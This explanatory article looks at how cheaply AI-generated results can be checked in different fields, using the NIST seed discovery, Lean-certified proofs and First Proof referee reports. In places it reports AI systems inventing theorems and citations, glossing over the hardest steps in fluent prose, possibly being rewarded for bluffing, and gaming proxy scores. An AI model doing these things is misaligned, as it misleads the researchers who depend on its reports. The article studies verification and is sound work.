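# Which scientific fields permit cheap verification of AI-generated results

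## What makes a scientific result cheap to check?

Verification means establishing whether a result is correct, as distinct from finding it. The time and effort required differ enormously between fields. A computer can confirm the factors of a large number in a fraction of a second, while testing a claim that some diet lengthens life takes years of following the people who eat it. The difference matters more now that AI systems produce proofs, programs, candidate drugs and whole papers faster than scientists can examine them. A system that is wrong most of the time can still be useful if a quick, reliable check removes its errors, but many errors remain if the check is slow or weak.

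### The elliptic-curve seeds

A discovery of October 2026 took very little work to check, and it also shows how much such a check can establish. It concerns the elliptic curves that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2000, which now secure much of the web. Each curve is an equation of the form y² = x³ − 3x + b, computed modulo a large prime, and someone could in principle engineer a value of b that weakens the encryption (Cook, *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, 2026). To prevent this, the standard derives b from a 160-bit number, the "seed", with a hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can choose a b and work back to a seed that produces it. But the seeds came from the National Security Agency (NSA) without explanation (Anthropic, *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins*, 2026). If the agency knew of a rare class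 of weak curves, it could have tried seeds until one produced a curve in that class. The worry had some basis, because the NSA had put a backdoor into a different NIST standard.

Human searchers had a wrong lead. Jerry Solinas, the NSA employee who produced the seeds, remembered hashing a joke sentence, something like "Jerry deserves a raise", but could never reproduce it and died in 2023. That year the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda, in *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty*, called on password crackers to find the sentence. Three years later, according to Faridi (2026) in *Anthropic’s Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds*, an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal Claude model without mentioning the sentence theory, and the model solved it in under thirty minutes.

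According to Owen (2026), in *What the solved NIST P-256 seed mystery means*, the model guessed that the NSA's software had used a random number generator from the C programming language's standard library, and wrote a scanner to look for traces of one. In some seeds, the top bit of every 32-bit word was zero, a pattern that this kind of generator always produces and that would occur by chance once in 5,810 times. For the seeds that showed less of the generator's output, the model recovered the internal state with lattice reduction, a standard technique for such problems, and then ran the generator backwards to its starting value. Every starting value for the curves in question was a clock reading between May 1997 and April 1998.

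Confirming the answer takes none of that work. In *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, Valsorda (2026) reimplemented the procedure. His program starts the generator at 871696354, which is 01:52:34 on 16 August 1997 counted in seconds from 1970, and reads off 20 bytes at a time. The 1,842nd batch is the published seed of P-256, one of the most used curves. Two years contain about 2²⁶ seconds, and allowing 2¹³ batches for each gives 2³⁹ strings. The chance that a particular 160-bit number would be among them by luck is about 1 in 2¹²¹. Anyone who doubts the result can run the code without trusting Anthropic, Claude or Valsorda.

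The run establishes where the numbers came from, but not whether the curves have a backdoor, although Cook writes that Anthropic's researchers "showed that the NIST curves were not seeded with a backdoor". The generator yields roughly twice as many usable seeds as the standards contain, and nobody knows why the standards omit the rest. For P-256, batch 876 would also have worked. Valsorda argues that even if the NSA could have picked any second in 1997–98 and any of the first 16 usable candidates, it would have had only about 2³⁰ options, or 30 bits of freedom, whereas the one concrete attack that cryptographers had sketched relied on 70. With so few options, it would have had almost no chance of hitting a small class of weak curves. The argument is strong, but it also assumes that no large class of weak curves has escaped 25 years of study, which rerunning a generator cannot confirm.

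### Certificates

The clock readings are a certificate, meaning evidence supplied with a result that lets anyone confirm it by a short mechanical procedure. The difference between the effort of finding a result and the effort of checking it is called the verification asymmetry. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives the example of two 1,000-digit primes multiplied together. Recovering the primes from their product is practically impossible, while confirming a proposed pair takes a split second. Checking can also take more effort than finding. The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, gives the example of the diet "Eat only bison and broccoli", which took a moment to state and would take years to test on a population.

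How easy a result is to check depends largely on the logical form of the claim. A "there exists" claim often comes with a certificate, because whoever found the thing can present it, as with the two primes or the clock reading. A "for all" claim often has none, because each confirming case covers only itself, and even after a million of them the next may fail. "No large class of weak curves exists" is a claim of this kind, though a disproof would be easy to check, since describing one such class would be enough. The same pattern appears well outside computing. In *The Paradox of Self-Consultation and A Theory of Epistemic Work*, Baumgaertner and Molyneux (2025) observe that people find it extremely hard to devise a counterexample-free analysis of a concept, moderately hard to think of a counterexample, and trivial to see that a given counterexample is genuine.

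There are exceptions in both directions. A mathematical proof can certify a "for all" claim because it is a finite text that covers infinitely many cases, and software called a proof assistant can check every step if the proof is written in a formal language. Few other fields have anything comparable. And many "there exists" claims in science also depend on a general claim. For example, producing a drug doesn't verify the claim "There is a drug that prevents this disease", because the claim is about what happens to patients in general who take it.

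### Wei's law and Wentworth's objection

Wei lists five properties of tasks that are easy to check:

1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. A check takes a few seconds.
3. Many solutions can go through the check at once.
4. The verdict has little noise, so it follows the real quality of the solution closely.
5. The check gives a continuous score, which makes it possible to rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them.

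According to Wei's "verifier's law", the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and AI will eventually solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. The mechanism is reinforcement learning, in which a model makes attempts, a checker scores them, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. A fast checker with little noise provides many useful corrections. People can also make a task easier to verify by doing work in advance. For example, reading code for errors is tedious, but a good set of test cases, once written, can be used to check any number of programs for the same task.

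John Wentworth, in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, thinks the intuition that verification is easier than generation rests on a selection effect. People get it from problems in NP, which is roughly the class of problems whose solutions are easy to verify, so Wentworth is unimpressed that the intuition holds for them. As a counterexample, writing a program that halts is trivial, but no algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts.

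Commenters under the post objected that anyone who writes a program that halts can be required to supply a proof that it does, and the recipient can reject both if they can't follow the proof. One commenter adds that, for a fixed question, checking never has to take more work than finding, because a checker can repeat whatever the finder did. Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato proved that discovering true statements about a program is at least as hard as checking statements that somebody supplies, and that the two problems are equivalent when the number of possible statements is finite. The diet example doesn't show that checking is harder than finding, because the inventor proposed eating bison and broccoli without finding out whether they are healthy. Similarly, when a language model writes a hypothesis in seconds and the test takes a decade, the test is part of the work of making a finding.

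Wentworth's objection still holds in another form, though. A second argument in the same thread is that a claim is hard to check when it must hold for every input and an opponent may be looking for an exception. Wei notes that any layperson can quickly tell whether a website works. The opposite example in the thread is that writing secure software is easier than verifying that software is secure, because security is a claim about every possible attack, not just one use. A defender of delegation replies that a reported flaw is easy to confirm, since the person who found it can carry out the attack. That is true, but fixing reported flaws never establishes that none is left.

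The two positions conflict less than their titles suggest, because Wei's law describes what happens once a cheap check exists, and Wentworth argues that such a check isn't guaranteed to exist. The evidence for the law also has a selection problem. Wei cites the many benchmarks that AI has solved, but also says that a benchmark lacking the first four properties would struggle to become popular, so solved benchmarks reveal little about tasks that are hard to check. The post *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* gave one hard-to-verify research task to 12 models spanning three years and found steady partial progress. A single task is weak evidence, but the result suggests that models can improve at work that is hard to check, in which case the supply of unchecked results will grow too.

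Whether a scientific result is easy to check depends mainly on whether reviewers can reject it if it comes without a certificate, meaning evidence that others can check. Reviewers in mathematics can require a proof, but the inventor of a drug cannot supply ten years of patients' outcomes when submitting the molecule.

### What a check costs

Wei's list covers speed and noise but leaves out money and expertise, and a check that needs little of one may need a lot of another. Refereeing a difficult proof requires no equipment, but few people may be able to follow the proof. A larger budget doesn't shorten a ten-year follow-up. Noise adds time and expense, because halving a random error takes about four times as many measurements. Finally, if a wrong result can pass by gaming the check, someone has to keep repairing the check.

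The total work of checking a paper also depends on how many readers have to repeat it. According to Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, checking a paper means identifying its central claims, locating the evidence for each, recovering the assumptions (including unstated ones), and judging whether the evidence supports the claims. The author works out this structure once, but every reader who wants to verify the paper has to reconstruct it from the prose. Ma argues that the labor of writing a plausible paper used to act as a rough filter, and that AI has weakened this filter without making checking comparably easier. Ma proposes publishing each paper with a "blueprint", a map of its claims, evidence and assumptions. This would save readers time, but it cannot replace repeating an experiment.

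Some of the work of checking a result is avoidable. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 automated research systems, most of them built on language models, and found that 83% had released code but only 38% had released the random seeds or execution traces that a reader needs to reproduce a run.

An expensive check is a different problem from having no agreed check. *Benchmarking real work* calls a task "fuzzy" when it is hard to evaluate, which can happen because the goal is unclear or because it is hard to tell whether anyone has reached a clear goal. Testing whether a drug lowers mortality over ten years has a clear goal. Researchers know what would settle the question but lack the time or money. There may be no way, at any budget, to settle whether one theory gives a deeper explanation than another. Cunningham (2025), in *LLM verification*,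 instead calls checks cheap where human judgment is itself the ground truth and expensive where the truth lies in the world. That seems right as long as the judges agree. When they disagree, asking them is still cheap, but their answers don't settle much.

### A ladder of checks

Ding and colleagues rank checks in eight levels by two criteria: soundness, meaning that the checker never accepts a false result, and resistance to gaming by the system under test.

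| Rung | Check | Typical setting | What may still be wrong after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Proof assistant | Theorem proving | The formal statement may not say what mathematicians meant |
| II | Executable tests | Coding, fitting equations to data | A correct output can come from a wrong mechanism |
| III | Physical instrument or simulator | Robotic laboratories | The measurement does not test the explanation |
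| IV | Tracing claims to cited sources | Literature reviews | A genuine source may not support the conclusion |
| V | Proxy or learned reward | Automated research loops | A system can raise the score without doing the task |
| VI | Expert judgment | Human–AI collaboration | The AI's framing can sway the expert |
| VII | Agreement among AI agents, or their logs | Multi-agent systems | The agents can share an error |
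| VIII | A model's own opinion | Models as judges | The model may favor long answers, or its own |

The ladder does not rank checks by cost. A model's opinion is among the cheapest checks and sits at the bottom, so the fields in a good position are those with a cheap check near the top. Ding and colleagues built the ladder mainly around computational research, and it has no rung for randomized trials or for causal inference from observational data. Rung III groups instruments with simulators, although a simulator can be no more accurate than its assumptions.

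The order of the rungs is less useful than Ding and colleagues' observation that the rungs apply to single claims, so one paper or system usually has claims on several rungs. Follow-up telescope observations can confirm that an AI agent chose the right object to look at (rung III) without testing its interpretation of the object's spectrum (rung VI or lower). An equation fitted to data earns rung II for predicting measurements held back from the fit, but the claim that it is the true physical law, rather than one of many formulas that fit equally well, is an interpretation. Ding and colleagues warn that readers tend to extend the credibility of the best-checked claim to the others. The reaction to the NIST seeds is an example. The seeds' match with the generator has a rung II check, but the claim that there is no backdoor rests on expert judgment.

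### Why a small error rate can swamp the truth

How accurate a check needs to be depends on what share of the candidates are true. Suppose an AI system proposes 10,000 candidates, of which 1% are true, and a check passes 90% of the true candidates and has a false-pass rate (the share of false candidates it accepts) of 5%. The check passes 90 true candidates and 495 false ones, so only 15% of the 585 that pass are true.

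Now lower the false-pass rate to 0.01% and leave everything else alone. About one false candidate gets through alongside the 90 true ones, and about 99% of what passed is true. In general, if a share p of the candidates is true, the check passes a share s of the true ones, and f is the false-pass rate, then the share of passed candidates that are true is

ps / (ps + (1 − p)f).

At least half of the candidates that pass will be true only if f is no larger than ps/(1 − p), which is about 0.9% here. The check must be stricter when true results are rarer. If the system becomes less selective and only 0.1% of its 10,000 candidates are true, a check with f = 5% passes about 509, of which 9 are true.

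A second check helps if its mistakes are independent of those of the first. Two independent checks with the same 90% and 5% rates would pass 81 true candidates and about 25 false ones, so 77% of the survivors would be true, but the second check would reject nine more true results. Two checks with the same blind spot would pass mostly the same errors. Repeated attempts make a wrong answer more likely to pass. If a system may submit 20 variants of a wrong answer to a check that errs at random 5% of the time, at least one will pass in 64% of cases.

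## What does a computer-checked proof settle?

Ding and colleagues put proof assistants at the top of their ladder. In 2026 AI systems used one of them, Lean, to certify results on several of the most famous problems in mathematics. A Lean check settles almost conclusively whether a theorem follows from its definitions and axioms, but people still have to judge whether it is the theorem they wanted.

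### How Lean checks a proof

This complete Lean file proves that the sum of two even numbers is even:

```lean
def IsEven (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k

theorem even_add (m n : Nat) (hm : IsEven m) (hn : IsEven n) :
    IsEven (m + n) :=
  let ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm
  let ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn
  ⟨a + b, by omega⟩
```

The first line defines n as even if there is some k with n = 2k. The next two lines state the theorem that for any natural numbers m and n, given evidence `hm` that m is even and `hn` that n is even, m + n is even. The last three lines prove it. They take a and b from the evidence, so that m = 2a and n = 2b, and use a + b as half of m + n. `omega`, an automatic procedure for arithmetic, then proves the equation m + n = 2(a + b).

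Lean expands these lines into a proof term, a fully explicit expression. In Lean's logic every statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type, much as 7 is an object of type `Nat`. A proof of a "there exists" claim is a pair, a number and evidence that the number works. A proof of a "for all" claim is a function, which here takes m, n, `hm` and `hn` and returns such a pair. Checking a proof therefore means checking types, which is also what a compiler does when it rejects a program that multiplies a number by a word.

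A small program called the kernel does this checking by applying a fixed set of rules to the term. The rest of the software can have bugs without causing the kernel to accept a false theorem. If `omega` made an arithmetic mistake, its term would have the wrong type and the kernel would reject it. The kernel would reject an AI model's faulty proof in the same way, because the result of the check depends only on the term.

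### What people still have to trust

A user of Lean still relies on four things: a kernel free of bugs that let false proofs through, acceptable axioms, correct definitions, and a formal statement that matches what mathematicians meant. Lean has three standard axioms, but an author can add others, including the theorem in question. Extra axioms are easy to spot because a Lean command lists the axioms behind any theorem, but no command checks whether the formal statement has the intended meaning.

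Suppose someone sets out to prove Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and writes this:

```lean
def IsPrime (p : Nat) : Prop :=
  ∃ d, d ∣ p ∧ (d = 1 ∨ d = p)

theorem goldbach (n : Nat) (h : n > 2) (he : n % 2 = 0) :
    ∃ p q, IsPrime p ∧ IsPrime q ∧ n = p + q :=
  ⟨1, n - 1, ⟨1, Nat.one_dvd _, .inl rfl⟩,
    ⟨1, Nat.one_dvd _, .inl rfl⟩, by omega⟩
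```

A number is prime if it is above 1 and every divisor of it is 1 or itself. The formal definition leaves out "above 1" and uses "there is a divisor" (∃) where it needs "for every divisor" (∀). Since 1 divides everything, every number counts as prime under this definition, and the proof writes n as 1 + (n − 1). The proof is valid, but the theorem it proves is not Goldbach's conjecture.

Real cases are usually less blatant. In September 2026 an anonymous user published a Lean-checked proof of a "Liouville" version of Goldbach's conjecture, made with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. 第一财经's *从物理难题到哥德巴赫猜想，头部AI公司加速挺进科学研究前沿* (2026) reports that in this version the two summands must be non-primes with an odd number of prime factors, so 8 = 2 × 2 × 2 can be one of them. The user was open about this, but a reader who saw only "Goldbach" and "Lean" could easily have been misled.

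*New Member* (Washburn, 2025), a post on the Lean community's forum, is harder to judge. It announced a 9,250-line proof of a famous physics problem, Yang–Mills existence and mass gap, with no added axioms and no `sorry`, the word that stands in for a missing proof in Lean. The proof rested on Washburn's own framework, called Recognition Science. The theorem's name contains "yang_mills", but the name doesn't determine what the theorem proves. That depends on how the 9,250 lines define terms such as `GaugeField`, so an outsider would have to read those definitions to know what the successful compilation established.

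### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 the number theorist Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, posted a four-page note announcing a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude. Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean code, with no paper. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and says that all non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, have real part 1/2.

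Eight days earlier Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had set out four questions that an AI-generated Lean proof should answer before anyone believes it. 新智元's *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证：Claude证明无误* (2026) describes how the Lean community worked through them in about a day:

1. Is the statement right? Alpöge proved the version already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of definitions and theorems, which Lean experts and number theorists had examined repeatedly.
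2. Does all the code compile? This takes about 100 GB of memory and 70 GB of disk. Dozens of people reported success, and the proof files they exported were identical.
3. Has anyone changed a definition or slipped in an axiom somewhere in the 17 million lines? Volunteers wrote a separate file that imports only Mathlib and restates the hypothesis. Two tools, comparator and con-leche, confirmed that Alpöge's theorem is the same one.
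4. Could the kernel be wrong? Lean's official kernel once had a soundness bug, which its developers fixed four hours after its discovery. As a precaution, volunteers exported the proof as a 61.6 GB file and ran it through several independently written kernels. One of them, nanoda, took 27 minutes 42 seconds, and con-leche took 3 minutes 15 seconds.

The fourth check shows how independent checkers help, because a false proof would have to exploit a matching bug in every kernel. The first check took little effort only because people had done the work years before, and that work involved more than copying a textbook. Mathlib's statement covers every complex number s at which zeta is zero, except −2, −4, −6 and so on, and except s = 1. Zeta has no value at 1, but every Lean function must return something for every input, so the library uses a conventional value there. That value isn't zero, so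 the exception for s = 1 is unnecessary, though harmless. If the value were zero, as it is for division by zero in Lean, a statement without the exception would have been false. Conventions like this are a common source of errors in formal statements, and finding them takes someone who knows both the mathematics and Lean.

On 21 November the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed the proof. Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) quotes their "full confidence" that it is correct. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), the endorsement covers the classical hypothesis, while the archive also has a generalization to a family of related functions. The formal statement of that generalization has to be read separately.

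The checks didn't produce an explanation. Days later, Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) reported that the proof still lacked a definitive mathematical exposition. Thang Luong, who leads work on AI proofs at Google DeepMind, had warned of this problem in the company's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), using the term "proof indigestion" for AI producing breakthroughs faster than people can review them.

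### Navier–Stokes, with and without a force

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. The Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar problem asks whether a flow that starts smooth can break down, and it comes in four versions. Proving A or B would show that solutions stay smooth, while proving C or D would show that they can break down, in unbounded space for C and in periodically repeating space for D. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof of C and D. In the construction, a vortex spirals inward and stretches, and its speed grows without bound in finite time while its energy stays finite.

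The description of OpenAI's code repository *NavierStokesAndEuler* gives the claim that Lean checked for version C: for every positive viscosity, there exist smooth initial data and a smooth force for which no global smooth solution with uniformly bounded kinetic energy exists. If the force didn't have to be smooth, the theorem would be nearly worthless, since an infinite force can produce infinite speeds in any fluid. And if the Lean definition of "smooth solution" were so strict that no flow could satisfy it, "no smooth solution exists" would be trivially true. The official problem description is public and precise, so a specialist can compare it with the Lean version clause by clause.

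A theorem can match the official problem and still leave open a question that people care about. Version C allows the prover to choose the force, so OpenAI's result didn't show that a fluid can blow up without one. Terence Tao wrote in September that experts widely expected it could, in a post about related equations on the blog What's new (*Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*). On 20 November Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster released a heavily AI-assisted proof of blowup with no force. Tao (2026) writes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* that this proof also has a computer-checkable version. Its formal statement includes no force, so no one can get the force's conditions wrong, but the definition of a solution matters just as much.

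### A case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture

The Cohen–Lenstra conjecture is a set of predictions from the 1980s about class groups, which measure how badly unique factorization into primes fails in different number systems. On 2 December 2026 Google DeepMind posted a proof of one case. Radar Digital's *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) reports that a team of AI agents did the work, guided by the mathematician Carlo Pagano, and that a computer checked the main theorems. People still have to confirm that the formal statements describe the right family of number systems and the right statistic, and to read the parts of the papers outside those theorems.

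### Quantum Yang–Mills: a checked proof that still took weeks

Yang–Mills theory describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force. Physicists have calculated with it for decades, but nobody had shown that the quantum version exists in four dimensions as a well-defined mathematical object. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that its models had proved this. Proving existence is the first half of another Clay problem, and the second half, the "mass gap", remains open. Lausson (2026), in *OpenAI affirme avoir résolu l'une des plus grandes énigmes de la physique*, reported that at first only five physicists could read the proof: David Gross, a Nobel laureate who chaired the group, Michael Douglas, Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov.

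Although the committee had a Lean proof, its members spent more than two weeks checking it. According to their statement of 3 November, they were checking that the definitions and problem statements corresponded to the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and that the formal version agreed with the informal one (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*). *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* (Linford, 2026) reports that they had affirmed the Lean version by 12 November, while a written proof of 1,147 pages was still unreleased.

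The comparison was much harder than for the Riemann hypothesis, whose statement is about a single function that Mathlib already defines. A formal statement about Yang–Mills must define what a quantum field theory is and then specify which one is Yang–Mills. Mathematicians handle the first part with a list of axioms that any such theory should satisfy, but very different theories can satisfy the same list. *Formalization of QFT* (Douglas, Hoback and colleagues, March 2026) gave a Lean proof that the free field, whose particles never interact, satisfies one such list. A theorem stating only that some theory satisfies these axioms would therefore follow from the free field, without involving Yang–Mills. For this reason, the official problem description, by Jaffe and Edward Witten, also requires the theory to match physicists' existing predictions for Yang–Mills at short distances.

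OpenAI's theorem had a weakness of this general kind. In the committee's statement of 25 November, Douglas and colleagues write that the formal theorem OpenAI first offered as the test of its claim was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory constructed was Yang–Mills theory. They wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them. No kernel could have caught the weakness, because the original theorem was true and its proof was valid.

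Someone who accepts the result today therefore relies on a proof assistant for the deduction and on expert judgment for what the result means. The experts had much less work than refereeing 1,147 pages, because they could concentrate on definitions and statements. But very few people could have done it, and one of the five experts, Douglas, had recently helped formalize a quantum field theory.

The committee also drew criticism for withholding the material while it worked. Its members reply that a short hold allows a proof to be published with an account of what it does and doesn't establish, and they cite the weak theorem and the missing credit for earlier work as evidence. The Riemann proof is good evidence for the critics, because dozens of people compiled the public code within a day. Public release clearly helps with the mechanical checks, but it probably helps less with definitions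 that few people can judge, although some people outside the five-member committee can. On 25 November the committee released the rest of OpenAI's material, marking each item as unassessed and listing the problems it already knew of. Much remains to be assessed, since KITP's *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group* describes the committee's remit as extending to the theory of quarks and to completions of the Standard Model of particle physics.

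### The cost of formalization

Turning an informal proof into a formal one used to be the slow step. Thomas Hales and colleagues needed more than a decade to formalize his proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, and finished in 2014. OpenAI's agents found the Navier–Stokes proof in 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra formalized and verified it in another 17. 第一财经 reported that Claude formalized the whole proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days of mostly autonomous work. These are showcase projects by companies with enormous computing resources, and a university group might wait longer. Still, reviewers can now reasonably ask for a Lean proof in many cases where the request would have been absurd a few years ago.

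Some experts already rely on such proofs. In August 2026 OpenAI published ten results with Lean proofs, which noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* lists. One concerns games in which two cooperating players share quantum entanglement, and shows that their chance of winning many copies of a game at once shrinks exponentially as the number of copies grows. Henry Yuen, who proved a weaker version in 2016, presumes in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that the new proof is correct, and mentions that a Lean formalization supposedly exists. That presumption is sensible for the logic, but a mathematician still has to confirm that each formal statement matches the open problem, as SiliconANGLE (2026) noted about the ten results.

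### How often is the statement wrong?

It is hard to say how often automatic translation misstates a theorem, because a misstated theorem compiles as readily as a correct one, so an expert has to read each statement to check it. One of the five results of 2026 is known to have come with a formal theorem that was too weak, but five famous results under intense scrutiny are a poor guide to the error rate in routine work.

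When AI systems attempt open problems in bulk, even a low rate of misstated problems could account for many of the accepted proofs, because a misstated problem is often far easier than the real one. Suppose a model translates 1,000 open problems into Lean and accidentally makes 2% of them trivial. A prover then solves all 20 of the trivial ones and 1% of the other 980, which is about 10. Lean accepts about 30 proofs, and about two-thirds of them don't solve the intended problem. Lean's kernel checked every proof correctly. The errors were made in translation, and they are overrepresented among the accepted proofs because the trivial statements were easier to prove.

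The risk is lowest where a trusted library already contains the statement, as one did for the Riemann hypothesis, and higher where whoever writes the proof must also write the definitions. Google DeepMind acknowledges that parts of mathematics can't yet be expressed in formal language. The groundwork in quantum field theory is recent, and Douglas, Hoback and colleagues presented even their formalization of the free field, the simplest case, as a proof of concept.

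Much of theoretical physics lacks rigorous proofs as well as definitions. Douglas (2026), in *Axioms for physical reasoning*, observes that most results there are not theorems, since physicists accept them on arguments that fall short of proof. For some, including the Seiberg–Witten solution of a relative of Yang–Mills theory, no rigorous proof is within reach. Douglas writes the physical reasoning into Lean as explicit axioms. Lean can then confirm that a conclusion follows from them, but physicists must decide whether to believe the axioms.

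## How are AI proofs and calculations checked when they are written in ordinary mathematical language?

Lean can check only proofs written in Lean, and most proofs are still informal, meaning they are written in ordinary mathematical prose. An informal proof leaves out many steps that a proof assistant would require, because specialists can fill them in. A referee, the specialist who checks a paper for a journal, has to judge which omissions are harmless.

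### What a referee does

A referee usually looks first for the few hardest steps in a proof and spends most of the effort on them. The referee checks whether each step is true in simple special cases, whether the cited papers contain the results that the proof takes from them, and whether the argument skips something hard. Journals rarely publish referees' reports, but First Proof, a project in which mathematicians test AI systems on unpublished research problems, does. In *First Proof Second Batch* (June 2026), Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues released the reports of about 30 referees on 39 AI-written solutions.

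One of these solutions, to a problem about maps between four-dimensional boxes, relied on two inequalities. A referee tested them by enlarging both boxes by a factor c. The left side of each inequality then grows as c⁴ and the right side as c⁵, so neither inequality can hold at every size. This one-line check is enough to reject the proof without reading the rest.

Citations take longer to check, because the referee has to open the cited paper. Another solution to the box problem deduced the answer directly from a theorem it attributed to an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who had set the problem. Guth's paper contains no such theorem, and the model had made up a result essentially equivalent to the one it had to prove. In a probability problem, two solutions credited key lemmas to papers that don't contain them. The referees found a counterexample to one lemma. They also noticed that a slightly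 weaker version of another would settle a form of an open conjecture, so it was very unlikely to be a routine fact from the literature.

Gaps can be even harder to spot. A solution to a problem about a randomly fluctuating equation needed a property to hold from every starting point, but cited a theorem that guarantees it only from "almost every" starting point, which allows exceptions with total probability zero. The whole difficulty of the problem was in handling those exceptions. Abouzaid and colleagues comment that a non-expert would have trouble isolating the error.

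### Fluent writing and the single gap

Referees also pick up cues from the writing. People who don't understand a subject tend to misuse its terms, and an author who is unsure of a step often explains it awkwardly or at suspicious length. These cues are weaker in AI-generated work because language models can write fluently about steps they have got wrong. Abouzaid and colleagues found that the AI solutions tended to treat routine parts in meticulous detail and gloss over the hardest steps, sometimes citing only "standard arguments". The referees called one solution generally lucid and readable, though its most crucial step was missing.

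Invented references used to be an easy sign of an unreliable AI proof, but they are becoming rarer. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that Aletheia, Google DeepMind's mathematics agent (an AI model that plans and carries out a task over many steps with tools), made up far fewer papers after it was trained to search the web, but still credited real papers with results they don't contain. These errors take longer to catch, because a referee can discover in seconds that a paper doesn't exist but may have to read a real one to find out that it lacks a particular theorem.

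A long proof with one subtle gap takes the most work to check. If one of a proof's 200 steps is wrong, a referee who checks 20 at random has a 10% chance of finding it. Good cues improve those odds by pointing to the weak steps, and without them the referee may have to check all 200. After finding the gap, the referee must still decide whether somebody can fill it. In one First Proof solution, the missing "fact" was probably true but not in the literature, and the referees spent a lot of time looking for a proof themselves. For another solution, a referee estimated that an expert would need between two days and a week to repair the write-up.

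### The first round of First Proof

In the first round of *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) posted ten questions from their own research on 5 February 2026 and kept their answers encrypted until 13 February. Each question had a proof of at most five pages that had never appeared in public. Anyone could enter. The organizers left correctness to discussion on an online forum, and didn't grade the solutions or verify that the AI systems had worked alone.

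The main entrants were Google DeepMind, OpenAI and researchers at Cursor, a maker of coding tools. OpenAI put forward six solutions as probably correct. Readers quickly found a flaw in one, and Feng and colleagues understand that experts accept the other five, which the model produced with some human guidance. Cursor's researchers had one solution accepted. DeepMind's Aletheia did best, solving six of the ten problems without human help, according to the majority verdict of experts DeepMind consulted.

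*Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) describes how DeepMind had its AI-generated proofs checked. The team asked at least two academic mathematicians about each problem, some of them partly affiliated with Google, and counted a proof as correct if a journal could publish it after minor revisions. The experts were unanimous on five problems. On Problem 8, in symplectic geometry, five of seven accepted the proof and two called it incomplete. None of them thought it contained an error, and they agreed that parts of two steps were sketchy, but they disagreed about whether fixing those parts counted as "minor revisions". Experts who agree on all the mathematics can therefore still reach different verdicts on an informal proof, because the verdict also depends on a convention about how much detail a proof needs.

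DeepMind ran two versions of Aletheia on Problem 7, and one gave a correct proof. The other gave a flawed proof, but Aletheia's own checker passed it and a second AI review recommended only fixes. The error was a false assumption about the Euler characteristic, which for a cube is corners minus edges plus faces, or 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. Swapping every point of the cube's surface with the opposite point pairs off the corners, the edges and the faces, so the total must be even. The flawed proof used a general version of this fact, which holds for shapes made of finitely many pieces. For infinite shapes, mathematicians can often still define the number, but the pairing argument fails and the number can be odd. The proof never showed that the shape it dealt with was finite.

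*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) later used this flawed proof to test an AI checker. Specialists on the problem assume without saying so that the groups involved are "linear", and a checker without this convention was liable to flag the unstated assumption and miss the real error. To test whether the checker could find the flaw, the researchers had to state the convention and remove a second argument that depended on the first.

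### How Aletheia checks its own proofs

Aletheia has three parts, all working in ordinary prose. A generator writes a proof, a verifier looks for flaws, and a reviser repairs them. The loop continues until the verifier approves a proof or the system reaches a limit on attempts. All three parts call versions of the same Gemini model, but Feng and colleagues found that the verifier catches flaws the generator missed if it sees the finished proof without the reasoning that led to it. As possible explanations, they suggest that training may reward a model for bluffing, or that a long chain of reasoning for a wrong answer makes the answer look more plausible.

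Aletheia can also give up, which saves experts from reading hopeless attempts. Its accuracy on the questions it did answer varied a great deal:

| Problems | How many Aletheia answered | How many answers were right |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad level | 29 of 30 | 96% |
| PhD-level exercises | Under 60% | Over 82% |
| First Proof, both versions | 12 answers, covering 6 of 10 problems | 9 of 12, by majority verdict |
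| Open problems posed by Paul Erdős | 212 of 700 | 63 of the 200 that experts could grade |

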